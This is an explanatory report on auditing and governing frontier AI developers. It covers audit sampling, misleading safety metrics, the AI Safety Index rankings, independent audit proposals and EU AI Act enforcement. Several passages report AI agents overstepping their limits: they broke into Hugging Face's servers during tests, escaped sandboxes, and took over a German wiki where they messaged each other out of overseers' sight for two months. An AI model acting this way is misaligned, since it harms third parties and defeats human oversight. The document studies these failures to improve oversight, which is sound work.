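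| Flaw and incident reports | Time from the first signal to the first action, including reports that are still open | An average that covers only closed reports |
| Reassessment | Releases, features or permissions that a finding changed | No finding has ever changed a decision |

Evidence that findings changed the company's decisions is the hardest of these signs to fake. If a red team logged 60 findings in a year and the company never delayed a release or restricted a feature, either the findings were all minor or they came too late to affect those decisions. A board can ask what the year's three most serious findings were and what the company did differently because of each.

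The auditor, not the company, should choose which records to examine. Suppose the pharmacy's software firm logged 200 findings last year and never retested 40 of them. An auditor who draws 15 at random has about a 97% chance of picking at least one of the 40. If the firm had skipped only ten retests, the chance of picking one of those would be about 55%. An auditor using a small sample will therefore usually catch a widespread failure to retest but may well miss an occasional one.

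She should also take five complaints from the pharmacy chain's files and check whether they appear in the firm's log, since a log can look tidy just because awkward reports never reached it.

A drill provides evidence that old records cannot. The auditor might send a realistic flaw report through the public form and time the response, or slip 20 known harmful conversations into the week's monitoring data. One senior person at the firm should know about the drill so it doesn't end in a real shutdown or a false report to a regulator.

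At a large provider, the auditor also needs to know who is supposed to do what. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) includes a checklist for assigning the EU Code's four risk responsibilities, one of which is assurance that the work is sound. The Code also requires the people who hold these responsibilities to have enough staff, money, information and computing power. An organisation chart is weak evidence by itself, because the person responsible for assurance can do little of the job without access to the monitoring logs.

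### Numbers that mislead

A low incident count can result from a safe product or from poor monitoring. Suppose 40 incidents happen every year and a company notices a quarter of them, so it reports 10. If better monitoring lets it notice half, it will report 20, although the product is no more dangerous than before. A board that pays bonuses for a low count would reward weaker monitoring. The board should look at the count together with the share of known cases that the monitoring catches.

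Reports organised by category can also leave out incidents. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* describes how OpenAI's agents took over a disused German-language wiki in 2026, where they communicated with one another for two months and wrote about 18,000 posts. OpenAI acknowledged the incident on 5 September, after researchers had found it. It has since sent the EU a report, but the Commission would not say when the report arrived. The EU Code sets reporting deadlines for security breaches and serious harm, and the incident fits neither category neatly, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*. A board that saw only a tally by category might never have heard of the incident, so boards should also ask for reports of unexpected behaviour that fits no category.

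A falling attack success rate may reflect only the results of old attacks. Suppose that last year the software firm ran 400 old attacks, of which 4% succeeded, and 100 new ones, of which 12% succeeded. The overall rate was 5.6%. This year it ran 900 old attacks, of which 1% succeeded, and 100 new ones, of which 12% again succeeded. The overall rate has fallen to 2.1%, but someone who invents a new attack is as likely to succeed as before. The firm should report the success rates for old and new attacks separately.

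Average repair times usually leave out flaws that haven't been fixed. If a firm fixed 12 flaws in three days each and has left eight others open for 90 days, it can truthfully report an average repair time of three days. The age of the unfixed flaws is more informative. Response times also depend on the starting point. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI notified the company two days after its own alarm, but more than seven weeks after the first warning signs.

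"We review 100% of alarms" is also weak evidence that oversight is working, because the reviews may be too quick. A person who clears 1,000 alarms in an eight-hour day averages less than 30 seconds on each.

### What outside rankings measure

Outsiders have tried to grade companies' safety work as a whole. The best-known attempt is the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks. The institute collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026, covering 37 indicators in six areas, from risk assessment to whistleblowing. Seven experts then graded each area against absolute standards, choosing their own weights for the indicators. The institute averaged their grades, counting an A as 4 points and an F as zero.

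| Company | Overall | Score | Risk assessment | Safety framework | Answered the survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | C+ | B- | Yes |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ | C+ | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C+ | C | Yes |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | D+ | C- | Yes |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | F | D- | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | F | D- | No |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D- | D | No |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | F | F | No |
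| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F | F | No |

The reviewers found that several companies had published fuller safety frameworks, but these sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, truly independent audits or clear decision-making authority. They recommended that OpenAI remove its leadership's power to overrule its Safety Advisory Group. They could not tell which body inside Google DeepMind could stop a deployment without the executives' agreement. A board member at either company could ask about these points at the next meeting.

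The scores are less useful for comparing how safe the products are. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), they rest largely on public documents, plus a survey. The four companies that did not answer the survey also have the four lowest scores. That could be because careless companies disclose little, or because reviewers give low marks when they have little to read. Answering the survey is itself one of the indicators. So is endorsing a 2025 statement on superintelligence, which does not help a buyer judge the quality of a company's monitoring.

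Comparing editions also requires care, because the institute added indicators on major incidents and military use after the previous one. The evidence stops five weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face. The index ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment because of its broad evaluations and outside testing. That may well have been fair, but none of the 37 indicators specifically covered the security of the company's test environments. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) rightly notes that the scores do not certify how safely a model performs in production.

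*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, from researchers at Stanford and elsewhere, measures only how much developers disclose. The average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, but the researchers had added new indicators and companies, so the fall probably overstates the change. They found that developers were especially secretive about how people use their models after release and the effects of that use, which outsiders would need to know to judge the monitoring.

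Watchdogs can also check individual promises. The Midas Project, a nonprofit, accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without the safeguards that OpenAI's own framework required for a model with high cybersecurity risk. If the accusation is correct, OpenAI might have broken California's law. OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework, but conceded that the wording was "ambiguous", according to Fortune (2026). The dispute is hard to settle from outside because both sides rely on the same unclear sentence. An auditor should look for such sentences before a company relies on them to release a model.

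### Proposals for independent audits

Rankings depend on what companies choose to publish, while an auditor could inspect internal records. An audit can also find problems that testing a model may miss. Someone who tested OpenAI's models last June might not have learned that the company had left its chain-of-thought monitoring off during hacking tests. An auditor could have quickly found this by comparing the company's monitoring policy with its logs.

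The most developed proposal is *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), by Miles Brundage and colleagues. Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, now runs a nonprofit that promotes such audits. The paper proposes that outside auditors check developers' safety and security claims using secure access to non-public information. Its four levels of assurance range from time-limited audits to continuous checks designed to work even if the company tries to deceive the auditor. The top level would be very demanding and makes most sense where a false claim could be catastrophic.

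Some pieces of an audit system already exist. The reviewers for the *AI Safety Index* credited Anthropic with committing to third-party audits in its framework. In the EU, the AI Office published the results of a workshop on what should count as a qualified and independent evaluator (European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*). It has also asked experts for advice on "embedded" evaluations of the most advanced models, presumably done by evaluators working inside the provider (European Commission's *Call for participants*).

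How auditors are paid matters as much as their qualifications. If developers hire their own auditors, as companies do for their accounts, an auditor who wants the contract renewed has a reason to be lenient. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013) provide good evidence of this from a two-year experiment on pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories there normally chose and paid their auditors, who systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were usually higher. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had others recheck a sample of their readings. These auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories then polluted less.

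The arrangement used for auditing smoke measurements could be copied for AI. A regulator could charge each large developer a fee, assign the auditor and have a second firm repeat part of the work. Judging a company's safety work is harder than measuring smoke, and rechecking is harder when two competent auditors can reasonably disagree. If an audit cost $5 million, a developer with annual revenue of $3 billion would pay less than 0.2% of that revenue.

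Governments could pay instead, which would make auditors independent of developers but expose them to budget cuts and political pressure. Insurers, investors or large customers might also demand audits and share the cost, but they care mainly about their own losses and less about harm to outsiders, such as someone whose server an escaped agent breaks into. Until a law creates a central fund, a developer can give its auditor some of the same independence by appointing it for a single, non-renewable term of several years.

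### The first EU enforcement

The European AI Office can demand documents without waiting for voluntary audits, and it began doing so three weeks after its powers took effect.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 2 August | The AI Office can enforce the rules on general-purpose models. It also opens channels for complaints, whistleblowers and firms that build on others' models. |
| 24 August | The first formal requests for information go out. |
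| 9 October | The AI Office's Scientific Panel of independent experts holds a special meeting on loss-of-control incidents. |
| 14 October | Euronews reports that the Commission is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over their agents' break-ins. |
| 4 December | Bloomberg reports that formal proceedings against both could open within the month. |

The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) is the source for the powers and channels. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives the date of the first requests. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers, adds that supervision had been "very cooperative" until then.

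The European Commission's August questions resemble those a good auditor would ask. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that some providers of the most advanced models had to explain how they prevent people or AI systems from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, how they use outsiders' safety recommendations and how they monitor a model after its release. The Commission did not name the providers. It left out some that it was already in close contact with, and it separately asked more than 30 companies about copyright.

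OpenAI and Anthropic had voluntarily handed over documents about the break-ins. According to a Euronews report described in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), the AI Office judged these insufficient and sent formal requests. Public accounts differ on whether the two companies first received requests in August or October. The AI Office most likely sent a general round in August, then followed up with questions about the incidents.

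Both companies have replied, but their answers are not public. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that a Commission spokesperson said on 4 December that the Commission had only sent requests and was "currently assessing the replies". The same article says the decision to open proceedings could slip to January. So the Commission has not found that either company broke the Act, and an investigation might clear them.

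If a company ignores a request, the Commission can issue a second one and then a fine. It can also evaluate a model itself or require specific measures. The maximum fine for breaking the rules is 3% of annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with revenue of $3 billion, the maximum would be $90 million.

Critics doubt that this is enough. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) quotes Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, who calls information requests a necessary first step that cannot enforce the Act alone. Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the Act, thinks the AI Office has the powers it needs but lacks resources and political backing. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, points out that a provider can answer a complaint by saying it has switched off the model and now uses another. The Commission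 should therefore ask for evidence that the provider has fixed the process that failed, since a new model tested in the same leaky sandbox would be no improvement.

### Whether the Act covers tests of unreleased models

The possible investigations also raise a legal question, because the break-ins happened during tests and some of the models involved were not on the market.

The Commission takes the broad view. It told Soares that providers of advanced models must assess and reduce systemic risks throughout a model's life, starting with its large pre-training run. The duty's purpose supports this reading, because a model can escape before anyone sells it. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, also warns companies not to assume that a model is out of scope because it stays in-house.

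The narrow view is based on the Act's structure. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher in Brussels, describes the Act to Soares as product legislation, built around putting things on the market or into service. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before that point, and Article 2(6) excludes models and systems developed and used solely for scientific research. The law firm Weil concludes that a general-purpose model used only internally is generally outside the Act.

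The exceptions give both sides some support. The exclusion for testing does not cover "testing in real world conditions", and an agent inside another company's servers is operating in the real world. But the Act defines such testing as a planned trial of a system for its intended purpose, which does not fit an accident well. Weil's conclusion also holds only if the internal model is not essential to a product or service and its use does not affect individuals' rights. A model that took people's private data might fail the second condition.

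*Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) tries to reconcile the provisions. "Putting into service" includes supplying a system for a company's "own use in the Union", so an agent that a laboratory's staff in Dublin use every day could be covered even if no customer sees it. Pistillo's reading excludes systems built and used only for scientific research, and probably also testing before staff start using a model. Even this fairly broad interpretation may therefore not cover a model that has never left the testing stage.

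The Commission's case is strongest where a model was already on the market, as GPT-5.6 Sol was when it took part in the Hugging Face break-in. It is fairly strong for early versions of models that the company later released, because the provider's duties apply throughout a model's development. It is weakest for a research model that nobody outside the laboratory used. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks properly during internal research. This argument would let the Commission focus on how the company managed risk, but the Act would still have to cover the model involved.

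A court may take years to decide whether the duties cover tests of unreleased models, so a laboratory should keep the same records for those tests as for tests of released ones. It would need the records anyway if a victim sued. Legislators could settle the question faster by stating that the duties apply whenever a test could reach systems outside the laboratory.

### Are the duties costly box-ticking?

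One objection to this oversight is that it produces documents instead of safety. Companies must pay people to write frameworks, reports and updates, and the cost is hardest on small firms. In the earlier example, the pharmacist's Monday review takes almost seven hours a week, or about a fifth of a full-time job.

Rao and colleagues provide some support for this objection. They list resource requirements and organisational incentives and culture among the obstacles to every kind of monitoring. Companies have trouble hiring people with the right skills and expanding their monitoring quickly, and checking compliance means working through a complex set of policies. The researchers leave open how to limit the burden on users. But they also report that people across the industry agree that monitoring is needed. The evidence is stronger against unclear and overlapping requirements than against monitoring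 itself.

The burden of oversight should fall mainly on those who can bear it. The heaviest EU duties apply to a handful of providers, and most AI systems have none. A company can save effort by keeping one record of each incident and using it for each regulator's report. If nobody can name a decision that a document is supposed to inform, and no law requires the document, the company should drop it and spend the time on testing.

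Incentives are harder to fix than paperwork. The person who finds a serious flaw a week before launch will make colleagues miss a deadline, and the people who benefit from the delay will never know about it. David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, left the company by early October 2026 and called its culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (2026). OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when needed.

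Robinson's criticism deserves weight because outsiders rely on the reports he oversaw, but it is one person's judgement. OpenAI's answer is partly true, since it paused training twice in the preceding two months. But both pauses followed incidents, and a healthy culture would also produce some delays before anything went wrong. The board can check for this by asking how often safety staff requested a delay in the past year, how often they got one, and who overruled them when they did not. It could also arrange for someone outside management to interview departing staff.

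### Who controls the evidence

A more serious objection is that companies choose the evaluators, hold the logs and write most of the reports, so a regulator or board may be judging only the evidence that companies chose to share. A Future of Life Institute comparison from late 2025 shows how much control companies had over outside tests.

| Company and model | Longest outside access before release | Publication of findings |
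|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Not stated | By evaluators, after company review and possible redaction |
| OpenAI, GPT-5 | Two to three weeks | By evaluators, but findings from before release needed approval |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Three to five weeks | Google's staff rated the results and wrote the reports |
| xAI, Grok 4 | More than five weeks | By evaluators, after company review and possible redaction |
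| Z.ai, GLM-4.6 | Not stated | By evaluators after release, without approval |

The institute found no comparable information for Meta, DeepSeek or Alibaba. Some of the terms may have changed since then, because the EU Code's duties had only just begun to apply.

The number of weeks that evaluators had access is also a misleading measure. xAI reported the longest period but did not name its evaluators, so nobody outside could ask them what they had found. OpenAI named its evaluators and let them test a version without safeguards, but it had the final say over what its safety report included about their work. It also finished the outside tests after many of its staff had started using the model, which was too late to protect against risks from internal use.

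A company can reasonably have some control over an evaluator's report. It may need to remove a working attack or a trade secret, and evaluators can make factual mistakes. But readers cannot tell whether a redaction was justified, so the evaluator should be free to state how much the company removed and whether the removals changed the conclusion. A regulator can also read the full version in confidence.

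Outsiders also have sources that the company doesn't control. Hugging Face found the intrusion before OpenAI did, and researchers found the posts on the German wiki. Staff can write to the AI Office through its whistleblower tool, and the pharmacy chain can keep its own record of wrong answers. An auditor who compares these records with the company's log will sometimes find an incident missing from it. The company needs better monitoring if it never noticed the incident, but if it noticed and left the incident out, the auditor has to doubt the rest of the log too.
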